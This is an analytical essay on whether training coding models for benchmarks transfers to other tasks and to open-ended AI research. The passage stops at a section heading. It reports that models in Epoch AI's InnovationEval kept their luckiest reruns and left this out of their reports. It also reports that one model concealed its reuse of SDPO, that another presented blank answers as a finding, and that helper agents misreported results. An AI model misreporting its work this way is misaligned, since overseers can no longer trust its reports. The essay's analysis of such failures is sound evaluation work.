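Almost half of SWE-bench Verified comes from Django, so models trained for that benchmark ought to be better at other Django work. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) tested seven such models in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*. They made three kinds of task from methods (functions attached to a class) in Django's code: writing a missing method from its description, finishing a half-written one, and repairing a broken one given the error output. They also tested the models on 341 recent problems from LiveCodeBench.

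The seven models had gained between 13 and 33 points on SWE-bench Verified, but across the four other tests, Shibaev and colleagues counted 10 improvements and 18 declines. Skywork-SWE, a typical case, had risen from 7.0% to 38.0% on SWE-bench Verified. On the other tests, it gained 4.7 points at writing Django methods but lost 2.5 at finishing them, 5.6 at repairing them and 0.9 on LiveCodeBench.

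The team then trained its own models to imitate correct answers, each on one kind of Django task. Every model improved at the task it was trained on, but only 5 of 18 comparisons on other tasks showed a gain. Training a 32-billion-parameter model to finish methods raised its score on that task from 60.2% to 74.7% but cut its score on repairing methods from 47.4% to 24.5%.

Many of the changes are too small to interpret individually, because with 359 test tasks and one attempt at each, a difference of up to about 7 points between two models could be chance. Two of the public models sometimes failed to follow instructions, which accounts for some of the largest losses. Six of the seven models improved slightly at writing methods. The results are stronger evidence that these models gained little on other tasks than that training made them worse in general.

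Transfer was also hard to detect because the tests differed from the training. The seven models had learned to work as agents over many turns, but Shibaev and colleagues gave them a single response and no tools, so they couldn't run tests and correct their mistakes. The original model's score of 7.0% on SWE-bench Verified also suggests that it struggled to operate the harness, so part of the later gain may come from learning to do that. The results therefore conflict less than they appear to with Surge AI's experiment, in which Mehta and colleagues tested models working as agents.

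The team works at JetBrains, which makes programming tools. Its own summary, *The Benchmark Meaning Gap* (2026), advises developers to try models on a sample of their daily tasks. That advice holds whichever explanation is right, because a higher SWE-bench score doesn't help a developer who wants half-written code finished unless the model also gets better at finishing it.

### Measuring the distance

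A more informative design tests one model at several distances from its training data. Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, trained a 30-billion-parameter coding model on 230 issues from SWE-bench Verified. The model first imitated recorded repair attempts. It then went through reinforcement learning, where it earned reward for a correct repair and also for writing tests that caught incorrect ones. These are the effects of the reinforcement learning stage:

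| Tasks | Number | Before | After | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training issues | 230 | 37.4% | 45.7% | 8.3 | 0.34 |
| New issues, same projects | 180 | 36.7% | 44.4% | 7.7 | 0.32 |
| New issues, other projects | 90 | 32.2% | 40.0% | 7.8 | 0.34 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 15.7% | 20.2% | 4.5 | 0.31 |

Scores fall as tasks get further from the training data, but the gain in log-odds hardly changes. The low final score on SWE-Bench Pro mainly reflects harder tasks, rather than a failure of the training to carry over. These estimates are rough. The one based on 90 issues from other projects is uncertain by about 14 points either way, and the team had already studied all the "new" issues while designing its method. The model solved no DeepSWE tasks before or after training, so that benchmark can't show whether its ability to finish such tasks improved.

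One skill did weaken as the faults became less like those in training. Mohsin and colleagues measured how often the model's own tests rejected an incorrect repair. The rate was 91% for kinds of fault used in training, 84% for new kinds of planted fault, 79% for faults that an unfamiliar model had written, and 74% for other models' real mistakes. The last rate was still 12 points higher than before reinforcement learning. Checking work is closer to research than fixing bugs is, and a score on familiar faults would overstate how well the model checks real mistakes by 17 points.

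Incomplete tests complicate all these comparisons, because part of a gain could come from more wrong programs passing the tests. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided much of that problem by using a program verifier, which checks whether a program meets a formal specification on every possible input. The models had to write a program and its proof. The reward depended on how many of the required proof steps succeeded, with penalties for weakening the specification or assuming what needed proof.

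On new tasks, the rate of fully proved programs rose from 66.1% to 93.5% on DafnyBench, a set of textbook-style programs, and from 56.3% to 100% on specifications drawn from SWE-bench issues. When the models also had to supply a working patch for the real project, which is harder, the success rate rose from 59.6% to 72.5%, as measured by the project's own tests. The trained models improved on three proof benchmarks that Ma and colleagues had kept out of training, including one with a programming language and a verifier that were new to the models. All three are versions of HumanEval's short exercises, so they test a change of language and tools more than a change in the kind of problem.

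### From terminal work to mathematics, and from office work to code

In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained small open models on 13,565 computer-generated terminal tasks, spread almost evenly over nine fields such as security and data science. Their 9-billion-parameter model rose from 49.4% to 65.6% on Terminal-Bench Lite, an easier variant of the main benchmark. It also improved by 8 to 14 points in three other harnesses. Measured in log-odds, these gains were between half and nine tenths the size of the first.

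The same model improved from 46.2% to 55.3% on SWE-bench Verified, and from 72.2% to 93.3% on two years of AIME problems. The mathematics gain is surprising because the model was trained on terminal tasks. Ivison and colleagues noticed that the trained model used the terminal to work through geometry problems, which the starting model didn't do. It may have only learned to use a computer better for mathematics. That gain still matters to a forecaster interested in research, because researchers always have computers available.

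Training on other kinds of work can also improve coding. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026), another study from Surge AI, used training tasks that included no software engineering. Mehta and colleagues report that this raised the model's SWE-Bench Pro score from 20.5% to 26.3%. Their own coding tasks produced a smaller gain on the same benchmark, though the starting scores were far apart. The training is very unlikely to have taught the model anything about the repositories. The study attributes the gain to the model getting better at setting goals, keeping track of the state of a long job and checking results, which helped it use what it already knew about code.

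Studies that test tasks less like code are less encouraging. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared 18 public models with their starting versions on 16 benchmarks. They call mathematics and code "structured", because solutions follow strict steps, and law, finance and medicine "unstructured". Models trained on structured tasks gained an average of 11.1 points in mathematics and 5.8 in code, but lost 0.3 in the unstructured fields. Because the public models differed in many ways, Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of one small model on 40,000 problems each. The copy trained on code got significantly worse at the unstructured questions.

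Some of those scores seem to reflect the format of the answers more than their content. One of the starting models scored 3.26% on PubMedQA, whose questions are answered yes, no or maybe. Random guessing would have scored about a third, so the scoring program probably couldn't parse most of the model's replies. The copy trained on unstructured problems also got worse at unstructured questions, which makes it harder to attribute the results to a difference between structured and unstructured reasoning. Hu and colleagues attribute them to fields such as law and medicine having too little in common with one another.

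Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, studied requests with no single correct answer. They trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts each. One copy was trained on mathematics problems, and a program checked its answers. Another was trained on ordinary chat requests, and its replies were scored by a reward model, which predicts what people would prefer.

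| Benchmark | Before | Mathematics, checked answers | Chat, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 71.6% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| HumanEval | 58.5% | 82.9% | 82.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended requests) | 4.3% | 29.9% | 61.2% |
| Arena-Hard (harder open-ended requests) | 26.5% | 64.2% | 79.4% |

The two trained copies have nearly the same scores in the first two rows, but the chat-trained copy won twice as often on AlpacaEval 2. A model trained on 46 times as many checkable problems scored 30.3%, which did not close the gap. The comparison somewhat favours the chat-trained copy, because a language model judged the open-ended answers and its preferences may resemble those of the reward model. However, the gap on Arena-Hard remained after a correction for length and formatting.

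### Transfer ratios compared

The table below puts these results on a common scale, the transfer ratio *R*, whose denominator is the log-odds gain on the benchmark closest to the training tasks. That benchmark is SWE-bench Verified for the models Shibaev and colleagues tested, new issues from the same projects for Mohsin and colleagues, Terminal-Bench Lite for Ivison and colleagues, and MATH-500 for Yin and colleagues. For Mehta and colleagues, the denominator is the average gain on SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 2.1, which have the same formats as the training tasks. The figures for Hu and colleagues come from their published odds ratios.

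| Study | Training method | Breadth of training tasks | Tested on | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohsin and colleagues | RL after imitation | Narrow: issues in a few projects | Issues in other projects | 1.1 |
| Mohsin and colleagues | RL after imitation | Narrow: issues in a few projects | SWE-Bench Pro | 1.0 |
| Mehta and colleagues | RL | Broader: repository and terminal tasks | Larger features (DeepSWE) | 1.1 |
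| Ivison and colleagues | RL | Broad: terminal tasks in nine fields | Repository issues | 0.5 |
| Ivison and colleagues | RL | Broad: terminal tasks in nine fields | Competition mathematics | 2.5 |
| Shibaev and colleagues, four public models | Imitation | Narrow: repository issues | Single-answer coding | −0.06 to −0.02 |
| Shibaev and colleagues, DeepSWE-Preview | RL | Narrow: repository issues | Single-answer coding | 0.05 |
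| Hu and colleagues, DeepCoder-1.5B | RL | Programming problems | Mathematics and unstructured fields | 0.4 |
| Hu and colleagues, three runs | RL | Mathematics problems | Code and unstructured fields | −0.4 to 0.2 |
| Yin and colleagues | RL | Mathematics problems | Short Python exercises | 2.8 |
| Yin and colleagues | RL | Mathematics problems | Open-ended requests (Arena-Hard) | 3.6 |

The row for four public models excludes the two that sometimes failed to follow instructions. It also excludes DeepSWE-Preview, which has its own row and is unrelated to the DeepSWE benchmark.

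Yin and colleagues started with a model fresh from pretraining, which had never learned to answer requests. Almost any further training would teach it that, and the benefit is largest on the benchmarks where it had been doing worst. Ratios far above 1 therefore don't mean that training on one task is the best way to learn another. Much of the ratio of 2.5 for mathematics probably comes from the model starting to use the terminal. A forecaster should disregard such values, since the models that companies sell have already learned to answer requests and use tools.

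When coding agents were trained by reinforcement learning and then took a different test as agents, the ratios were between 0.5 and 1.1. The ratios were about zero when the test allowed only a single answer. All of these ratios are imprecise. For example, the interval for Mehta and colleagues' gain on DeepSWE runs from about zero to nearly twice the estimate, so their ratio could be close to zero or well above 1.

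### Why the results disagree

The training method may explain the failures in the table, since most of them involve imitation. Huan and colleagues compared imitation with reinforcement learning, using only mathematics problems, and found that gains from reinforcement learning carried over better. They attribute the difference to whose text the model learns from. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, which keeps its other behaviour mostly intact, while imitating text from another source changes that behaviour much more. On their account, imitation should preserve other behaviour nearly as well if the model imitates its own work.

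Mohsin and colleagues' results fit that account. Their imitation stage, which used recorded attempts by the same model they were training, raised the score by 3.4 points on new issues from the same projects and 3.3 points on issues from other projects. That is a transfer ratio of about 1, although 3.3 points is only three tasks out of 90. Of the seven models in the Django study, only DeepSWE-Preview improved more often than it declined, and Mehta and colleagues note that its developers used reinforcement learning alone. But its transfer ratio is only 0.05, so the training method can't be the whole explanation. Testing agents on single answers probably matters at least as much.

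The variety of the training tasks does not by itself determine whether gains carry over. Ivison and colleagues trained the same 9-billion-parameter model on thirteen collections of tasks with the same settings. In one of them, SWE-smith, 95% of the tasks are software engineering, mostly repairs of planted bugs. Training on it raised the Terminal-Bench 2.1 score from 20.5% to 27.3%, compared with 29.6% for their own, far more varied collection. TermiGen, whose tasks are spread much more evenly across fields, raised the score only to 21.2%. But SWE-agent-LM-32B, one of the models that got worse at three of the four tests in the Django study, was trained on recorded runs from SWE-smith. Transfer from the same tasks can therefore be good or poor, depending on how developers use them and how the model is tested.

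The evidence on task quality is stronger. Ivison and colleagues used a language model to inspect their tasks, and it flagged 76.4% as having graders too weak to enforce a correct solution. Repairing the tasks raised the trained model's score on Terminal-Bench Lite from 59.8% to 65.6%. Training on the unrepaired tasks had still produced a gain of 10 points, so weak graders reduced the benefit but did not eliminate it.

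Mehta and colleagues link the trained model's habit of testing its own work to their hidden graders. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that hidden tests are common in coding environments, so hidden graders can't easily explain why their results differ from others. None of these studies compared training with visible tests and training with hidden tests on the same tasks. Mohsin and colleagues came closest, by changing what the grader rewarded. Their model scored 39.6% on new issues when trained with rewards only for correct repairs, and 43.0% when good tests were rewarded as well.

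The starting model's strength affects the results, but not in a consistent direction. When Ivison and colleagues trained models to imitate existing collections of terminal runs, the scores of the newer Qwen 3.5 models fell by up to 10 points, while those of the weaker Qwen 3 8B rose by up to 9. Their reinforcement learning raised a strong 27-billion-parameter model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 only from 43.6% to 43.9%. But the even stronger Kimi model gained 14.6 points on that benchmark after training on Surge AI's tasks. Apparently, a strong model can still improve if the training tasks are hard enough.

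Finally, some gains may come from unequal testing. Tu and colleagues point out that reports often give the trained model more attempts, or better settings, than the model they compare it with. The effect can be large: extra attempts alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on the Go tasks in *SWE-rebench V2* by 10 points. Tu and colleagues retested published models on mathematics with the same prompts, the same checker and 32 single attempts per problem:

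| Model and benchmark | Published score | Retested score |
|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 46.7% | 30.9% |
| STILL-3-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 39.3% | 31.5% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 43.1% | 38.5% |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B, AIME 2024 | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-1.5B, AMC 2023 | 79.3% | 85.7% |

Of the 14 retested scores, eight had been too high and six too low, and the average overstatement was about 2 points. An error of that size is enough to erase a small gain but not to create a trend. AIME 2024 also has only 30 problems, so changing the random seed and sampling settings can move a score by 3 to 5 points.

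This criticism applies to some of the coding studies more than others. Mehta and colleagues ran both of their models with the same settings for everything except the two leaderboard scores. Shibaev and colleagues took the seven models' SWE-bench scores from the developers' reports, which may overstate them. If the true SWE-bench gains are smaller, the transfer ratios should have smaller denominators and so be higher, but the numerators are so close to zero that the ratios would still be small. Contamination could also distort the ratios by raising scores on older benchmarks, such as SWE-bench Verified, more than on new ones.

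### How far these tests are from research

None of the benchmarks in these experiments measures research judgement. In every coding test, someone else had chosen the problem and defined success. The same is true of MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions that supply the data, the question and the scoring method. *KLong* (2026) reports gains on MLE-bench for an agent trained to handle very long tasks. Open-ended chat requests have no fixed answer, but a judge's preference between two replies is weak evidence of whether an experiment was worth running.

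The trained Kimi model's check on its equation solver is the closest this evidence comes to showing research judgement, because designing an experiment includes choosing a test that could expose a wrong assumption. But Mehta and colleagues describe only a few such cases, and in each the specification already defined the correct result. Researchers often have to design a test without knowing what the correct result would be.

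Weighing weak evidence includes recognising when it doesn't support an answer. On a set of factual questions, Tu and colleagues found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model left 2,492 unanswered, while a version trained for reasoning left only 63. Accuracy on the questions both versions attempted stayed at about 17%. The larger DeepSeek-R1 also left far fewer questions unanswered than DeepSeek-V3, the model it came from, but accuracy on the shared questions rose from 27.5% to 34.6%, and R1's stated confidence matched its accuracy more closely. So training on checkable answers can go with better or worse judgement about uncertainty, and a forecaster can't determine which has happened from a benchmark that scores a wrong answer and no answer the same.

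## How well models do at research itself

In 2026 several groups tested research ability more directly. They gave agents a question, a budget and days to work, and compared the results with what human researchers had produced or would accept. These tests left more decisions to the agent than tasks where the aim is to raise a score on a fixed metric. Agents were already strong at that kind of task. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites cases where agents beat human experts at improving small language models and at using weaker models to train stronger ones.

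### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether an agent can invent a machine-learning method as good as a recently published one. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) gave early results in October. The method to match was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a language model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither Claude Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol had seen the SDPO paper. Each had a strong existing method to beat, no internet access and 3,000 GPU-hours (about 16 days on a machine with eight graphics chips). The agents had to come up with ideas, implement and test them, interpret the results and decide what to try next.

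The result is the share of SDPO's improvement that the agent's method achieved:

$$\text{share} = \frac{S_{\text{agent}} - S_{\text{baseline}}}{S_{\text{SDPO}} - S_{\text{baseline}}}.$$

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over the baseline, but it also made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar training times and counted only the part of the method that was within the scope of the task, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol copied. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

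Both models overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores, which selects for lucky runs. The transcripts show that both models recognised the problem. In its own notes, Fable 5 gave the hope of a luckier checkpoint (a saved version of the model) as the only reason for its reruns, but its final report barely touched on them, and Sol's left them out. The models could have removed the bias by training the chosen version again and reporting only the new runs.

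Epoch AI also tested models that already knew the answer:

| Model | Knowledge of SDPO | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 15% of SDPO's gain at similar training times |
| Fable 5 | None | No improvement |
| GPT-6 Astra | Probably from its training data | The highest score of any model, but below SDPO's |
| Fable 5.1 | Probably from its training data | Tried SDPO, then dropped it |
| Fable 5 | The text of the paper | Below SDPO's score |

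Astra's method came from a partial reimplementation of SDPO. The model never mentioned SDPO when it presented its method, though it had searched the starting code for that name. Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments.

These runs suggest that coming up with the idea was only part of the difficulty. SDPO works, so Fable 5.1's negative results probably came from a faulty implementation or from tests too small to show the benefit. A researcher who trusted the method would have looked for the fault, but Fable 5.1 misjudged the evidence and dropped SDPO. A benchmark that supplies both the method and the tests would not have exposed this mistake.

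InnovationEval's early results cover only one method, and SDPO is a demanding comparison. Most ideas that researchers try never become papers, so a human team with 3,000 GPU-hours and the same instructions might often have failed too. Kirgis and colleagues left Fable 5 out of their main experiments because, they write, Anthropic deliberately limited its abilities on frontier AI research. If those limits applied in InnovationEval, Fable 5's result understates what Anthropic's strongest model could do. Owen and Bye expect rapid change, and think that recent models score far better on this task than models from a year earlier would have.

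### Two unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues used a method they call *shadow evaluation*. An agent works on the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent can't have memorised the answer or find it online, and the reviewers know the question unusually well.

The two questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. One was whether researchers can break a language model's "persona" down into separate traits and control them by changing its weights. The other was how to detect when new data makes TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, less accurate. The method had to ignore harmless changes in the data and work without labels for the new data.

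Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for up to six days in a general-purpose harness called OpenClaw. It had $3,000 for its own use of the model, separate credits for graphics chips, a virtual machine and the open web. It could delegate work to copies of itself, and it could send drafts to an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper. These are the authors' grades:

| Criterion | Personas paper | TabPFN paper |
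|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, "Reject" | 1, "Strong Reject" |

The engineering went well. The agents surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled complete papers. When four rented machines kept crashing because of a missing system directory, an agent found and fixed the fault. People had to patch one bug in the harness, and they extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft. Before the experiment, 9 of 11 collaborators predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors.

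The agents' opening ideas were also good. Both sets of authors found them similar to their own early approaches, and the reviewers found minor results of interest in each paper. The agents began to struggle when their first experiments failed.

On the personas question, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. On the TabPFN question, it rejected all six approaches it considered within fourteen hours, using small or artificial datasets. It then argued that no alarm based on the model's internal workings could beat simpler methods, and spent most of the remaining time supporting that claim. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, objected that a few failed attempts cannot show that nothing would work.

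A short calculation shows why giving up so early is a mistake. Suppose an idea has a 30% chance of being right, and a small experiment detects a real effect 30% of the time and reports a false one 5% of the time. After a negative result, the chance that the idea is right is

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.7 \times 0.95} \approx 24\%.$$

The experiment has barely changed the odds. If it could detect a real effect 90% of the time, a negative result would lower the chance that the effect is real to about 4%, and dropping the idea would make sense. The agents started with their most ambitious ideas and kept rejecting ideas after weak tests, so they were left with the least interesting ones.

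The agents also made poor use of criticism. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, the AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the problems the human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also gave too much weight to the verdict of one outside reviewing tool that was more lenient than the rest. They could have started a fresh copy with no memory of the failed approach, but rarely did.

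Two other failures had less to do with scientific reasoning. Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent, although they could check the balance at any time. They also lost track of instructions as the days went on. Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have led to rejection without review, and one agent never used the paid review the researchers had given it.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking in these runs. The agents dropped attractive claims when the data didn't support them, and the main agent caught five cases where its helpers had misreported results. The choice of model doesn't fully explain the sharp contrast with InnovationEval. GPT-5.6 Sol inflated its score in InnovationEval, but when Kirgis and colleagues gave it the TabPFN question, it recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding. The difference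 may come from the task, since agents in InnovationEval had a score to raise. In METR's tests, o3's rate of reward hacking also depended heavily on the task.

### How much two rejections can show

The collaborators' median forecast was that agents could produce an acceptable paper 30% of the time. At that rate, two attempts would both fail about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), so two rejections are weak evidence about the success rate. The low grades and the records of how each project failed are more informative.

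The reviewers could have been biased. They knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had spent months developing their own answers. One member of the team running the experiment had co-written the original TabPFN paper. Some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, as they acknowledge.

However, much of the criticism doesn't depend on taste. The TabPFN paper's alternative alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes in the data and 0.60 on real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The AI reviewer, which had no competing paper to defend, also objected to inferring a general impossibility from six hand-designed statistics. Its agreement is weak support, because it was never given a good paper to review and might have rejected any paper.

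Blind review by strangers would avoid some of these biases but add a lot of noise. NeurIPS has twice sent the same papers to two committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if they were reviewed again. The makers of one AI system submitted three of its papers to a workshop, and one passed the acceptance threshold. With review this noisy, a developer who submits enough papers will eventually get one accepted, so the number of submissions matters as much as the acceptance.

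The harness may also have hurt the agents' performance. The OpenClaw bug forced 14 restarts on the TabPFN question and five on the personas question, and the agent lost some of its working memory each time. Kirgis and colleagues therefore repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. Sol improved on the first attempt by finding a dataset with real changes, but its experiments were again too small and it produced no new method. It also made the opposite mistake with its budget, spending the $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left.

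In a comment on Kapoor and Narayanan's summary of the study, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), a reader argues that how agents budget time and decide when to stop exploring depends partly on the harness. The team repeated only one question in one other harness, which can't rule that out, particularly as they spent less time tuning the second harness. They also had Fable 5 try to improve the first harness, but this didn't help much. Fable 5 made broad changes based on single examples, a fault much like the ones it was supposed to correct.

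### Everyday research work

Most research work consists of tasks smaller than writing a whole paper. Epoch AI's Automation Reports collect tasks that its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics. Graders judge the results by the standard for human employees, using a list of requirements for each task. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

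An output that meets 13 of 20 requirements still needs someone to find and repair the other seven, which may be the hardest, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that Epoch AI could hand over 65% of the work. Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every one of these tasks if a person had submitted it. Models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments.

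In one pilot experiment, Astra was testing other models and set their word limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It reported the missing answers as a finding about the models' abilities. The code worked, and a grader that checked only whether the experiment finished would have passed it. A person reading the output would probably have asked why so many answers were blank.

The average also leaves out some progress. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and the organisation now partly automates that step. If evaluators keep removing tasks models have mastered, the average can stay at 65% while the share of work AI can do grows, so forecasters should also count the removed tasks.

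METR's capability update of November 20 covers gradable tasks and tasks that need judgement. It added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. It gives a four-month doubling time for METR's earlier time-horizon plot. At that rate, the horizon grows eightfold in a year, compared with 3.3 times at the seven-month rate that Kwa and colleagues found for the years since 2019.

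The results on judgement were weaker, Newsroom America reports. In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and the METR researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The first test is more relevant because evaluation design is part of AI research and METR's staff do it for a living. Grading philosophical arguments is less closely related to AI research, but it requires weighing reasons that no program can check.

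Judgement is improving too. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. This seems to conflict with the finding that no design was useful, but a design may be competent without adding anything METR needs. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, and the ratings are too coarse to calculate a doubling time comparable to the one for time horizons.

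The growth rate of time horizons seems more certain than the length of any one horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend after allowing for errors in the human working times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a plausible systematic error could make horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. If every human time is too high by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor and the growth rate stays the same. The trend would be wrong if the error grew with task length, for example because METR had timed more skilled people on the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test for that.

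Progress on gradable tasks can make human researchers faster even if agents can't run whole projects. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people with a randomly assigned AI model had eight hours to speed up a fine-tuning script. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The script's running time was easy to measure, and METR had chosen the task, so the experiment doesn't show how much better the newer model would be at deciding what to work on. The effect may be larger inside companies. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes METR's November assessment of Anthropic as strong evidence that full automation of AI research is closer than Davidson had thought.

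### Results in mathematics and theoretical computer science

The evidence that models can do research is stronger in mathematics and computer science, where people or programs can check the answer. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses a language model to propose changes to programs. An automatic evaluator scores the results, and the system builds on the best programs. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a well-known 1969 method needs. The method was new, but people had chosen the problem and supplied the evaluator.

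In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by solving five of the six problems. The problem setters already had solutions, so the result is better evidence of skill at finding proofs than of skill at research.

Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, also points to new data on AI's growing role in mathematics publications.

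The Olympiad proofs are evidence against the idea that models can only improve a score step by step. A proof that is 90% complete may be worthless, and no intermediate score shows whether an approach is getting closer. Finding a proof usually means trying several approaches and abandoning those that fail. Kirgis and colleagues describe agents that couldn't solve problems creatively or back out of dead ends, but that can't be true of models in general.

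Still, the problems had features that most AI research lacks. People had already stated them exactly, and everyone agreed on what would count as a solution. An expert can check a proof without repeating the search that produced it. Solving the problems didn't depend on noisy measurements or on judging whether a dataset was good enough.

A low success rate is also tolerable when results are easy to check. If each attempt at a proof succeeds 1% of the time, 500 independent attempts will produce at least one valid proof 99% of the time, and the checker will find it. Suppose instead that agents write 10,000 empirical papers, of which 1% are sound and important, and that a reviewer approves 90% of the good papers and 10% of the bad ones. The reviewer will approve 90 good papers and 990 bad ones, so only one approved paper in twelve will be good, and someone will still have to identify which. A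 forecaster comparing the mathematical results with the shadow evaluations would therefore want to know how many problems went unsolved and how many attempts failed.

Models can therefore produce original results when a proof or measurement can settle whether the results are right, but the evidence doesn't show broad research skill. Some AI research can be checked this way, including work on faster algorithms and more efficient training. Kapoor and Narayanan expect rapid progress there, but they doubt it will lead to broad self-improvement. The results in mathematics and algorithm design are consistent with rapid progress. They provide less evidence about how well models can study questions such as whether a language model's personality has separable traits, where part of the work is deciding what would count as an answer.

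### Why agents fail at open-ended projects

At least three explanations fit the weak results. Models may lack research judgement. They may have it but be held back by harnesses that lose instructions or mismanage budgets. Or companies may not have trained them on this kind of project. These explanations can overlap, since models may lack judgement because they weren't trained on such projects, but how soon the results could improve depends on which ones apply. A better harness, for example, could arrive within weeks and work with existing models.

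Current evidence partly supports each explanation. The harness could most easily explain the exceeded page limits and the unspent money. It is a less plausible explanation for Astra's misreading of the blank answers, because avoiding that mistake required noticing something odd in a single set of results. Fable 5.1's move away from SDPO also looks like poor judgement, though a bug in its code may have misled it. More thinking also helped in the shadow evaluations. Trial runs of Opus 4.8 without reasoning produced much worse papers, but the main runs had the same underlying faults.

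Models' success in mathematics fits the explanation that they do best on the kinds of tasks they were trained on. Companies have trained them heavily on mathematics with checkable answers, whereas a research project lasting weeks rarely comes with a grader. Air Street Press' *Beyond hill climbing*, an essay from an investment firm, describes early signs that training agents on more, and more varied, tasks improves their results on problems they haven't seen. But people can also check mathematical answers afterwards and discard the failures, so it's unclear how much of the success is due to training.

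Experiments that change one thing at a time could distinguish between the explanations. The table lists the results expected under each explanation. Here, "missing judgement" means a weakness that training on similar projects would not quickly fix.

| Experiment | If judgement is missing | If the harness is at fault | If training is lacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, much better harness | Little gain | Large gain | Little gain |
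| A person chooses the directions, the agent does everything else | Large gain | Little gain | Large gain |
| Same harness, model trained on research projects in other fields | Little gain | Little gain | Large gain |

In the second experiment, the person should not remind the agent of deadlines or instructions, because reminders would also make up for faults in the harness. InnovationEval's runs with the paper supplied come close to this design. The agent was given a direction known to work and still fell short, so choosing the direction can't have been the only problem. It still had to make the later decisions itself, such as whether to trust a negative result.

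A cheaper test would use records of projects that have already failed. Researchers could take the TabPFN project at hour fourteen, give a short summary of the evidence to a fresh copy of the model and to several experts, and ask each what to do next. Other experts would then rate the answers without knowing who wrote them. If the fresh copy's answer was rated as highly as the experts' answers, the original agent's trouble probably came from working through days of accumulated text, which a harness can help with. If the fresh copy also proposed a paper arguing that nothing works, the problem would be the model's judgement.

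Testing the explanation from training is more expensive, because it requires a grader for research. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers might fill this role, since they found many of the same faults as human reviewers. But the AI reviewers saw only papers that deserved rejection, so they would first have to show that they can reliably tell strong unpublished papers from weak ones in a mixed set. Even then, a model trained on their grades might learn to write papers that exploit their mistakes, so people would still need to grade some of its projects on questions from outside the training set.

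## Whether benchmark trends have pulled away from research performance

Agents' weak results on open-ended projects don't prove that benchmark trends have become misleading, because models may always have been worse at such projects than at benchmark tasks by about the same factor. A forecaster could then apply the same correction every year. That correction fails if ability on benchmarks and ability on open-ended projects grow at different rates.

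### A wide gap and a widening gap

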